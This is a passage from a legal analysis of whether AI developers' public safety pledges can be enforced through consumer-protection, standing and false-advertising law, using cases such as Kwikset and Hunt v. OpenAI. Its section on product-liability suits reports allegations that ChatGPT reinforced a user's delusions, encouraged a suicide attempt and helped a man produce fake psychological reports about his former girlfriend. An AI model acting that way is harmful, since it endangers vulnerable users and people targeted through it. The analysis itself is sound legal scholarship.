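A safety pledge can also be much more definite than Exxon's reports. Ostrager required a statement specific enough to "guarantee some concrete fact or outcome", and Exxon had said only that it applied emission costs to projects "where appropriate". A developer's claim that it has tested a particular model, or has set aside a fixed amount of compute, is easier to rely on than Exxon's statement. It also concerns the present, so the developer could not dismiss it as a guess about a distant year such as 2040.

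### Do customers and investors act on safety pledges?

There seems to be no published study that directly tests whether people choose an AI product, or trade a developer's shares, because of a safety pledge. The nearest evidence concerns privacy, trust and the risks companies report to investors.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through an online panel and weighted the results to match the population of AI users. Each participant made six choices, each between two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people at the company could read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers included sponsored content. Zou estimated from these choices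 that keeping human reviewers out of their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to participants, more than any other feature.

This is the kind of evidence that could establish materiality for a privacy promise. It does not show that a pledge about catastrophic risk is material, since none of the plans included one. A researcher could fairly easily add a feature such as independent testing for biological weapons risks and see whether people would pay for it. But people might overstate how much they value safety, because they don't have to pay for the imaginary plan they choose.

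Zou also asked participants to rank the platforms by trustworthiness. Among the 592 who ranked both, 59% placed Anthropic's Claude above OpenAI's ChatGPT. Yet 58% of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT and only 7% on Claude, so people don't choose a platform on trust alone. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that people come to trust such products by using them rather than from reputation. If so, pledges may do little to attract customers. But the figures could also mean that people who already trusted Anthropic were more likely to try Claude. The ranking also did not separate trust over catastrophic risks from trust over personal data.

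In another privacy experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. On average, they bid close to the theoretically optimal amount, though those who used the personalized AI tended to bid too much. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* cautions that many real labels may give a weaker signal than a perfect guarantee. A safety pledge that the company can revise is an even weaker signal than those labels.

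For investors, the best evidence comes from company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents in which AI systems had caused harm to the risks the companies involved had disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Even with much broader risk categories, they found no disclosure for 42% of incidents.

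The illustrative calculation would predict this pattern, because a system failure can drive away the company's customers, while damage to democracy mostly falls on others. But the evidence is indirect. Filings show what companies and their lawyers considered material, which may differ from what investors would want to know, and the incidents were smaller than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

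Some evidence suggests that markets pay attention to AI risks. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have read the warnings and allowed for them. If a company had instead assured investors that it had a safeguard, its share price might fall more sharply when they learned that it did not, but that would need its own study.

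Such statements can also become less informative as they become more common. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, but that the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it. Safety frameworks could become less informative too, now that California requires every large developer to have one. An investor or customer would then learn little from a developer having one, and a plaintiff would have to show that a particular promise inside it made a difference.

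## Suits by users: reliance and financial loss

A private lawsuit needs a real customer, while the FTC can build its case around a hypothetical one. Suppose a woman is choosing between two chatbots that each cost $20 a month. One developer says on its website that it tests every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that it reserves a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling future systems. She subscribes to that developer's chatbot because of those claims. A year later she learns that both were false when the company published them, and she wants to sue under California's UCL.

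### What Proposition 64 requires

Proposition 64, a 2004 ballot measure, restricted private UCL suits. It targeted lawyers who set up sham consumer groups, searched public records for trivial violations by small businesses, and demanded a few thousand dollars to settle. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. The attorney general and local prosecutors are exempt from these requirements.

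In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court turned this wording into a two-part test. The plaintiff must show an economic injury, and the unfair practice or false advertising must have caused it. For instance, she might have paid more or received less in a transaction than she otherwise would have, or had to buy something she otherwise would not have needed. An intangible injury does not qualify, even if it would be enough in federal court. But the economic injury can be tiny. The court, borrowing a phrase from federal cases, wrote that an "identifiable trifle" is sufficient.

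### Reliance on a long campaign

In 2009, the California Supreme Court addressed the causation requirement in *In re Tobacco II Cases*. Smokers had sued cigarette companies over a long campaign of allegedly deceptive statements about the health risks of smoking. The trial court decertified the class because it thought every smoker in it had to satisfy Proposition 64. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that only the named plaintiff, who sues on behalf of the others, has to do so.

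That plaintiff must prove that she actually relied on the deception, but the court made this easier. The false statement need not be the only or main reason she bought the product, as long as it played a substantial part. If the statement was material, a court can infer that she relied on it. And if it belonged to an "extensive and long-term advertising campaign", she does not have to identify the particular advertisements that persuaded her. The court drew on two earlier cases in which smokers had won even though neither could point to a specific advertisement and both had heard that smoking might be dangerous.

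Much of this helps the chatbot subscriber. It does not matter that she also liked the way the chatbot wrote, or that she had seen articles doubting the company's sincerity. The rule about long campaigns helps her less, because cigarette companies advertised heavily for decades, while AI developers have made their safety pledges since 2023, often in blog posts and technical documents that few customers read. A subscriber who only had the impression that a company was "the careful one" would have to persuade a judge that a few years of posts and interviews amounted to such a campaign. A subscriber who had emailed a friend a link to the pledge on the day she signed up would have a much stronger case.

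She also has to have seen the pledge before she paid. Monthly billing helps her because each renewal is another payment. If she first read the pledge in March and would otherwise have canceled, she could claim the payments from April onward.

An activist cannot satisfy the reliance requirement by subscribing in order to sue. Reliance means believing that a statement is true, and Werdegar cited with approval a decision against a woman who had bought a product because she suspected its label was false.

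### The lock buyers

The subscriber's harder task is to show that she lost money, since the chatbot worked. The lock buyers in *Kwikset* had the same problem. Kwikset had labeled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some contained screws or pins from Taiwan and others were partly assembled in Mexico. Nobody complained that the locks were defective or overpriced. A lower appeals court ruled that the buyers had suffered only the frustration of a "patriotic desire", because they had received working locks for their money.

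The Supreme Court disagreed. A person who buys a lock for $25 must value the lock described on the label at more than $25. If she would not have bought it knowing the truth, she must value the actual lock at less than $25. If it is worth $20 to her, she has lost $5, however well it works. The court compared her to someone who buys a counterfeit Rolex that keeps perfect time, and to an observant Jew who unknowingly buys nonkosher meat.

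The Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Broadly Construes Unfair Competition Law* criticizes this reasoning, arguing that the court had already weakened Proposition 64 in the tobacco case and "considerably loosened" it again here. The dissent objected to letting a buyer's private motives determine whether she could sue. Werdegar answered that fraud law has always done this, since it lets people sue over a lie only if they believed it. That is a fair reply, but the dissent's worry applies to safety pledges, because almost any subscriber could say after a scandal that she signed up because of safety. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the case early has to accept her word, though she would have to prove it at trial.

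### Is internal research part of the product?

The developer would probably reply that it sold her a chatbot and that its research budget is its own business. *Kwikset* partly answers this. The court recognized that many people care how a product was made even if this does not affect how it works. It mentioned conflict-free diamonds and union-made goods, and quoted its own remark in *Kasky v. Nike* that labor practices matter to many buyers.

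The subscriber's claim about testing fits this reasoning well. Testing for biological weapons risks is part of how the developer prepares a model for release, much as assembly is part of how Kwikset makes a lock. Her claim about research is harder. If the developer had spent nothing on controlling future systems, it would have built the same chatbot in the same way. On this claim, she is more like someone who pays extra for coffee because the roaster says it gives 1% of its revenue to replant forests.

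The coffee buyer has a good argument under *Kwikset*. She would not have bought the coffee if she had known the truth, so she valued it at less than she paid. But a judge could decline to go that far, because the opinion is about labels and its examples (the meat, the wine, the diamond) all concern the thing the buyer took home. A pledge in a blog post about research on systems that do not yet exist is not on a label and does not describe what the buyer received.

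Users have begun to sue AI companies over their internal practices. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two people allege that OpenAI misled them about who reads their conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Human review of chats is also invisible to users and does not change the chatbot's answers, but it involves their own data. Zou's survey, which valued keeping human reviewers out at $11.20 a month, suggests one way to price the practice. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for research on future AI systems.

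### A dollar a month

The financial loss from a broken promise about an ordinary feature is much easier to calculate. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, subscribers allege that Anthropic advertised its $200-a-month plan as offering "20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which costs $17 to $20. They got 20 times as much in any five-hour session, but a weekly limit also applied. The plaintiffs calculate that, for one model, they got only six times as much per week. Six Pro plans would cost at most $120, so by a rough estimate a subscriber overpaid by at least $80 a month.

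On November 6, 2026, the judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case proceed. He also rejected Anthropic's argument that its subscriptions were neither goods nor services under another California consumer statute. But that statute covers only personal use, and one plaintiff had not given enough detail to show that he wasn't using Claude for work.

For a safety pledge, the calculation might go as follows. If the pledge raised the price of the monthly subscription by about 5%, from $19 to $20, each subscriber overpaid by $1 a month, or $12 a year. A million subscribers would have overpaid by $12 million a year.

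Twelve dollars is enough for standing, but proving the 5% would be difficult. The rival chatbot in the example also costs $20 and comes with no such pledge, which suggests that the market price includes nothing for safety. The subscriber can still say that the pledge was worth a dollar a month to her, but most of the million others probably never saw it. The California Supreme Court allows refunds in a class action without proof that each member was deceived, but only of money that the company may have acquired through the deception. If only 2% of subscribers stayed because of the pledge, and the price would have been the same without it, that amount might be nearer $240,000.

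Even $12 million would be only about 0.0014% of the value of an $850 billion developer, the size assumed in the earlier calculation. Abandoning a large research program could save the company far more.

A judge might also refuse to order refunds. After the original trial over the locks, the judge found the labels false but gave consumers no money back, partly because refunds would have been expensive to administer. The Supreme Court later held that a buyer can sue even if she is ineligible for a refund, and disapproved three earlier decisions that had said otherwise, as The UCL Practitioner's *Kwikset expressly disapproves Buckland and Citizens of Humanity on restitution issue* (2011) reported. She can still seek an injunction, a court order to stop the practice, which is the main remedy under the UCL.

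An injunction against deception usually targets the deceptive statement rather than the conduct it describes. The order against Kwikset barred it from putting "Made in U.S.A." on locks with foreign parts, but did not require it to make its locks in America. A developer under a similar order could comply by deleting the page about its safeguards. Its customers would then be better informed, but the danger to them and everyone else would be the same.

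### Free users

Many people use chatbots without paying. A free user who read and believed the same pledge has the same grievance as the subscriber, but he has spent nothing, so Proposition 64 seems to bar his claim unless he can identify some other loss.

A free user might argue that he lost his data, because he would not have shared his conversations with the company if he had known the truth. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether personal data counts as money or property under the UCL. Even if the judge accepted that it does, he would have to explain why a lie about biological weapons testing made his conversations more valuable to the company or less valuable to him. He might instead switch to a paid rival and claim the cost, but the developer would answer that nobody required him to buy anything. His claim is stronger if he upgrades to a paid plan because of the pledge,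 since he can then claim what he paid from that day on.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Many online services require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Their terms often add a class waiver, which prevents customers from combining their claims. The waiver could in practice keep the subscriber from bringing a claim at all, because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $12.

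The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A California couple had sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free, and the Court held that the state could not refuse to enforce their arbitration agreement on the ground that it ruled out class actions. Lawyers have sometimes responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, since the company usually has to pay a fee for each. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract must leave customers some forum in which to seek an injunction that protects the general public.

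Companies cannot always send a case to arbitration. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, accusing it of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing, and a federal judge refused to let Microsoft move the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The judge did dismiss the users' antitrust claim.

### Putting the pledge in the contract

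The subscriber would have a simpler case if the developer had written its pledge into her terms of service or into a warranty, which is a seller's promise about what it is selling. She would not have to prove that the developer lied. If it sincerely promised to test every model and later stopped to save money, it would still have broken the contract. She would generally not need to show that the promise persuaded her to subscribe. The developer would also struggle to argue that its research was unrelated to the product after listing that research among the things she was paying for.

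Her loss would still be about $12 a year unless the contract set a larger sum. The developer writes the terms and has little reason to offer individual subscribers more. It would probably limit its liability and reserve the right to change its safety practices.

A large business customer has more bargaining power than an individual subscriber. A hospital group that spends $5 million a year on a model could insist on a 5% credit, worth $250,000, if the developer skips a promised test. It could also demand prompt notice of any change and the right to cancel without penalty. These terms would let the customer act before anybody was hurt, and losing several big contracts could cost a developer more than a class action by subscribers. But the terms protect the public only to the extent that the customer enforces them, and the hospital group may prefer to accept the credit and keep quiet about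 the skipped test.

### Suits over deaths, self-harm and stalking

The best-known suits by ChatGPT users and their families are about physical and psychological harm. In February 2026 a judge brought a group of them together in San Francisco as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group began with twelve suits, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that it had grown to about two dozen by late July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

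Their main claims are that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent. Neither requires the victim to have believed a safety pledge. Several of the suits add a consumer claim under the UCL, but it can be a small part of the case. In Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (complaint dated July 1, 2026), Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt in March 2025. He seeks damages for his injuries and, under the UCL, a refund of his subscription fees. He paid from at least May 2024 through June 2025, which at $20 a month would be $280.

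In his UCL count, Lines alleges that OpenAI marketed the model as safe while knowing that its safety features routinely failed. If the count rested on deception alone, he would probably need to identify a particular statement he read before subscribing, which he has not done in the count, or prove a long marketing campaign. But he also accuses OpenAI of breaking a criminal law against encouraging suicide and of practicing medicine without a license. The California Supreme Court limited its reliance rule to claims based on misrepresentation, so those accusations may not require reliance, although Lines must still show that he lost money as a result of the alleged violations. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, likewise accuse OpenAI of offering unlicensed psychotherapy. The law firm McGuireWoods called this an "unconventional consumer claim" in *When AI Allegedly Goes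 Wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's safety statements matter more elsewhere in the Tech Justice Law complaint, as evidence of what the company knew. The complaint quotes Altman's assurance that OpenAI was "committed" to doing more on safety, then alleges that he overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week. A jury could treat the contrast as a sign of carelessness even if Lines had never heard the assurance. Another count alleges that Altman negligently took charge of the safety work himself. That claim also doesn't require proof of reliance, though someone must have been injured.

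In the case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published on December 1, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

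No court appears to have decided whether any of these UCL counts is valid. The clearest ruling in a case with a UCL count is procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and their estates sued OpenAI separately, hers in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because it duplicated the state case. On April 13, 2026, the judge refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reported that both suits make the same claims, including a UCL claim, which can now proceed in both courts.

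On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing on May 6, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. His former girlfriend had sued under a pseudonym four days earlier, alleging that he used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She also alleged, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), that OpenAI had once deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it after a human review. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts after she sued. Her complaint includes a UCL count, but she could get the order without having paid for a subscription or believed a safety pledge. She told the court that she was in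 immediate danger from a particular man, whereas nobody can yet claim immediate danger from a catastrophe that a developer has only made more likely.

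## Suits by people who bought nothing

Suppose a developer has stopped testing its models for their ability to help make biological weapons, but its website still says that it tests every one. A nurse who has never used a chatbot learns of this. She has paid the company nothing, so she has no refund to claim, but she wants a federal judge to order the developer to resume the tests before anyone gets hurt.

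Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Under the test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the nurse needs a concrete injury of her own that has already happened or is imminent. The developer's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling in her favor must be likely to remedy it.

Her injury is a slightly higher chance of dying in an attack, which she shares with everyone else in the country. Causation is hard to prove because the developer both stopped testing and lied about it. Stopping put her in danger, but a company that openly drops a voluntary safeguard has usually broken no law. The lie may be unlawful, but it made her less safe only if the truth would have led someone else, such as a regulator or a big customer, to make the developer resume testing. Judges are reluctant to guess what third parties would have done.

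The usual remedy for deception is an order to correct the false statement, but a correction would leave a plaintiff who bought nothing in as much danger as before. She needs an order requiring the company to resume testing.

### A chain of possibilities

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They feared that the government would pick up their calls to clients and sources. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". It would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used this particular law to do it, got approval from the surveillance court, succeeded in intercepting something, and caught the plaintiffs' own messages.

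The nurse's claim depends on a similar chain of events. The untested model must be capable of helping with a weapon, an attacker must get past any remaining safeguards, he must go through with the plan, and the weapon must work. Even if each step had a 50% chance of happening, independent of the others, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. The nurse would also have to be among the victims.

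Some of the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had paid to fly abroad to talk to people in person. The Court held that plaintiffs can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending, so the nurse can't get standing by stocking up on masks.

But the Court acknowledged in a footnote to the same opinion that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, and it repeated that alternative a year later. Much of the argument since then has been about how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

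### Asking for an order and asking for money

Whether someone who bought nothing can sue depends partly on the remedy they seek. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the bureau did not send it to anyone during the period at issue. The Supreme Court held that this larger group could not collect damages for the risk that a business might have seen the alert.

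A person at risk of harm may seek an injunction to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". To get damages, the person must show that the harm occurred or that the risk caused a separate injury. The Court gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she cannot sue for damages over the risk alone.

The nurse therefore cannot collect damages for living through a dangerous year, and if the developer quietly resumes testing before she sues, she probably has no federal claim at all. The Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as an injury. Distress would be a strange basis for a suit over a false assurance, since the assurance presumably made people less anxious while they believed it.

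Two news sites brought a copyright case against OpenAI, saying it had used their articles for training without the copyright information attached. In November 2024, a New York judge found no concrete injury that would support damages or an injunction, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024). Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) explains that she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of the sites' articles, given how much other material OpenAI had used. The nurse's risk is also small, though the harm she fears is much worse than plagiarism.

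### When a small probability was enough

Some courts have accepted very small risks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a federal rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By the pesticide industry's own estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of developing a nonfatal skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., first ruled that the group lacked standing, then changed its mind on rehearing. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. (The group still lost on other grounds.)

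The earlier illustration assumed that an abandoned safeguard added a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. If all the victims were among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the nurse's added chance of dying would be about 1 in 340,000. That is close to the risk in the pesticide case, and death is worse than a treatable cancer. A group with 500,000 members would lose one or two of them on average.

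But the average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The pesticide would almost certainly make a few of the group's members ill, although nobody could say which ones. The AI disaster has a 99.9% chance of hurting no members and a 0.1% chance of killing about 1,500, so the group's lawyer could not truthfully say that even one member would probably be hurt. Scientists could also estimate the pesticide's cancers from data on ultraviolet light, whereas the 0.1% is an assumption, and a real estimate would rest heavily on expert judgment.

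*Baur v. Veneman*, a 2003 case, helps the nurse more because nobody could yet count victims. A man who ate beef challenged a government policy that allowed the sale of meat from cattle too sick to stand, saying the meat could spread mad cow disease. Although nobody had yet found the disease in American cattle, a federal appeals court in New York let him sue. A week later the government announced the first infected American cow. But the court emphasized that the lawsuit concerned food and drug safety and that the government had acknowledged the danger. AI developers often acknowledge the dangers of their models in the same documents that contain their pledges.

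Other decisions have made these arguments harder to use. In 2007 Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the *TransUnion* opinion, wrote as a D.C. Circuit judge that a plaintiff must show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is taken into account. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that some of their many members would be affected, and required them to identify a specific member who would be. A group would struggle to identify which of its members a future pandemic would kill.

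### Earlier suits over catastrophes

The closest precedent concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, built under the French-Swiss border. In 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii because they feared the collider might create something, such as a tiny black hole, that would destroy the Earth. They sued CERN and several US agencies that had supported the project (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008). The judge dismissed the case that September, when the collider was not running (*Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, Scientific American).

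Wagner appealed and lost on all three parts of the standing test. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and that speculative fear is not an injury. Even if it were, the American government's failure to write an environmental impact statement had not caused the danger, because CERN owned and ran the collider. A ruling for Wagner would not have stopped the experiments either, since nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

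The decision is not binding precedent, and a suit against an AI developer would avoid some of Wagner's problems. An American developer controls its own models and is easy to sue in an American court. The Ninth Circuit also asked for a "credible threat of harm", and a developer that has published a plan for preventing a catastrophe would struggle to dismiss the danger as imaginary, though it could still deny that skipping one test makes the catastrophe likely.

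In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the same court had rejected a suit by a computer specialist who argued that the military's computerized warning systems could start a nuclear war by mistake. The judges said his expertise did not give him the personal stake he needed to sue.

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear power plants challenged a federal law that limited compensation after a nuclear accident to $560 million. The Supreme Court found that they had standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, so it did not decide whether the risk of an accident was enough. People who live near a data center could likewise complain of noise or polluted air. But the neighbors in *Duke Power* persuaded the Court that the plants would probably not exist without the limit, and a data center's neighbors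 would find it much harder to show that it would close without a false pledge.

### The Hawaii suit against OpenAI

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii. He wrote in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Scientific American) that he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI and was "at the end of my rope". He wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had already endorsed. One was the superalignment pledge, which he described as a commitment of 20% of the company's "computational resources", omitting the pledge's qualifier "secured to date", as Florida later did.

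Hunt tried to hold OpenAI to its public commitments through claims based on public nuisance, product liability, and a doctrine in Hawaii's constitution about protecting natural resources. He did not sue for deception. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

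On September 17, 2025, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint for lack of standing. *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) quotes eight of Hunt's allegations, most of them about jobs, tourism, the Hawaiian language and misinformation, and italicizes their uses of words such as "could", "may" and "might". The judge found these harms too speculative and too general, and saw no sign that they would affect Hunt differently from anyone else in the state. Citing *Johnson*, she also rejected his argument that his expertise gave him standing. Hawaii's own courts may be more generous to experts, as Hunt argued, but he sued in federal court.

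The judge also doubted that the order Hunt wanted would help, because other companies with similar systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though new rules would have reduced global warming only slightly. The Court wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". The judge answered that Congress had specifically authorized that kind of challenge, which relaxed the usual requirements. No statute gave Hunt a similar right.

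The court let Hunt refile every claim except the one based on Hawaii's constitution. He filed a new complaint and asked for an injunction, and on October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that OpenAI again argued that possible future harms are not injuries and that barring it from Hawaii would not prevent them. There seems to be no published ruling on the new complaint.

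A better complaint would name one false statement, the safeguard that OpenAI had dropped, and an expert's estimate of the added danger. If only OpenAI had a model with the dangerous ability, the complaint could also answer the point about other companies. But it would still describe a danger that everyone shares, and federal judges have shown little patience with such suits. In May 2024 San Francisco judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft that mixed allegations about stolen data with warnings about AI's risks to humanity. *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024) reports that he dismissed the 204-page complaint in a two-page ruling. Chhabria accepted that AI might raise grave concerns but reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Lawyers quoted in the trade press are skeptical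 too, as the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* shows.

Two climate rulings from 2026 suggest that the federal appeals court for California and Hawaii has not become more lenient. In April it rejected a suit by young people who said the government discriminated against them by giving less weight to future harms in its cost-benefit analyses. The judges found that the plaintiffs met none of the three requirements for standing (Adler, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*). In June the court ruled against 22 young people who had challenged three of President Trump's executive orders on energy (ELR, 2026, *Lighthiser v. Trump*). Scientists can measure climate change much better than they can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. But the climate plaintiffs were asking judges to overturn national policies,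 and an order to run one promised test would be far narrower.

### Kasky v. Nike

Article III does not bind state courts, so a state can let people sue without any injury. California used to do so, which led to a case very much like a suit over a safety pledge.

In the 1990s, journalists and activists accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories that underpaid and endangered their workers. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 under the UCL and California's false advertising law, alleging that the denials were false. He did not claim that the denials had led him to buy Nike shoes or had harmed him. He sued on behalf of the public, as the law then permitted.

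Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its side of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3, holding that the statements were commercial speech, which the government can prohibit if false or misleading. The court looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to sell its products, and it was addressing actual and potential customers, including universities, which buy a lot of sports equipment. The court added that a commercial audience can include people, such as reporters, who are likely to pass the message on to buyers.

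By this test, a developer's claim that it checks every model for weapons risks is probably commercial speech, even in a blog post or an interview. The developer knows the facts about its own laboratory and can verify them before publishing. The dissenters in *Kasky* objected that Nike had to answer in court for its mistakes while its critics did not. A developer under attack from activists could make the same complaint, and courts outside California don't have to follow the majority.

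The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the free speech question. Nike settled soon afterwards and paid $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories, so no court decided whether its statements were false. Proposition 64 passed the next year, and someone in Kasky's position can no longer sue in California. The California ruling on commercial speech is still good law, and the state's attorney general can use it.

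### Nonprofits in the District of Columbia

Washington, D.C., still allows the kind of suit that California ended. Its Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets a public interest organization sue over a deceptive practice on behalf of consumers who could have sued themselves, if it has enough of a connection to their interests. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), a challenge to advertisements for Hormel's "Natural Choice" meats, the District's highest court held that such an organization does not need an injury of its own.

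A second decision from the same court is even more relevant to safety pledges. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, accused Coca-Cola of presenting itself as sustainable while producing enormous amounts of plastic waste. It cited the company's public goals, such as using at least 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirations and did not describe any particular drink. In 2024 the appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that goals and general statements can mislead consumers about what a company is doing, but it did not decide whether Coca-Cola's statements had misled them.

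An AI safety nonprofit could use this law against a developer that announced a research program and then gave it almost no resources. The nonprofit would not have to find a subscriber who had read the announcement. Free users might also count as consumers, because the statute's definition covers people who receive a service as well as those who buy one. The developer could not easily avoid the suit by moving it to federal court, because a federal judge who found that the nonprofit lacked standing would ordinarily have to send the case back rather than dismiss it.

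This is probably the best route for a private plaintiff who bought nothing, but the nonprofit would represent the chatbot's users rather than the nurse. It would still have to persuade a judge that the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them.

### Suits by competitors

A rival developer may have lost more from a false pledge than any subscriber did. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also forbids false claims in advertising about the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of a company's goods, services or commercial activities. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), Static Control alleged that Lexmark, a printer maker, had told companies that refurbished its used toner cartridges that using Static Control's microchips was illegal. The Supreme Court unanimously let Static Control sue. It held that the act protects businesses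 whose sales or reputation suffer because of a false claim, and that a disappointed customer cannot sue under it.

Two developers compete to supply the hospital group that spends $5 million a year on a model, and both say they test for weapons risks. One has stopped testing, and the money it saves lets it offer a lower price. If the hospital group chose the cheaper model believing that both developers were equally careful, the honest developer has a strong claim for the lost contract. Its loss is concrete enough to sue over in federal court, and a judge can award it the other company's profits as well as its own damages.

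The honest developer must show that it lost the sale because of the lie, so its claim again depends on whether customers care. If the hospital would have taken the lower price anyway, the claim fails. The developer must also find out that its rival stopped testing, perhaps from an employee who changed jobs. Suing also exposes the developer's own safety records to its rival's lawyers. If companies all have embarrassing gaps between their pledges and their practice, they have good reason not to sue one another.

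### Promises made to a government

Developers have also made pledges directly to officials, such as their 2023 commitments to the White House. The nurse might argue that the government obtained those promises to benefit people like her, and that she should be able to enforce them.

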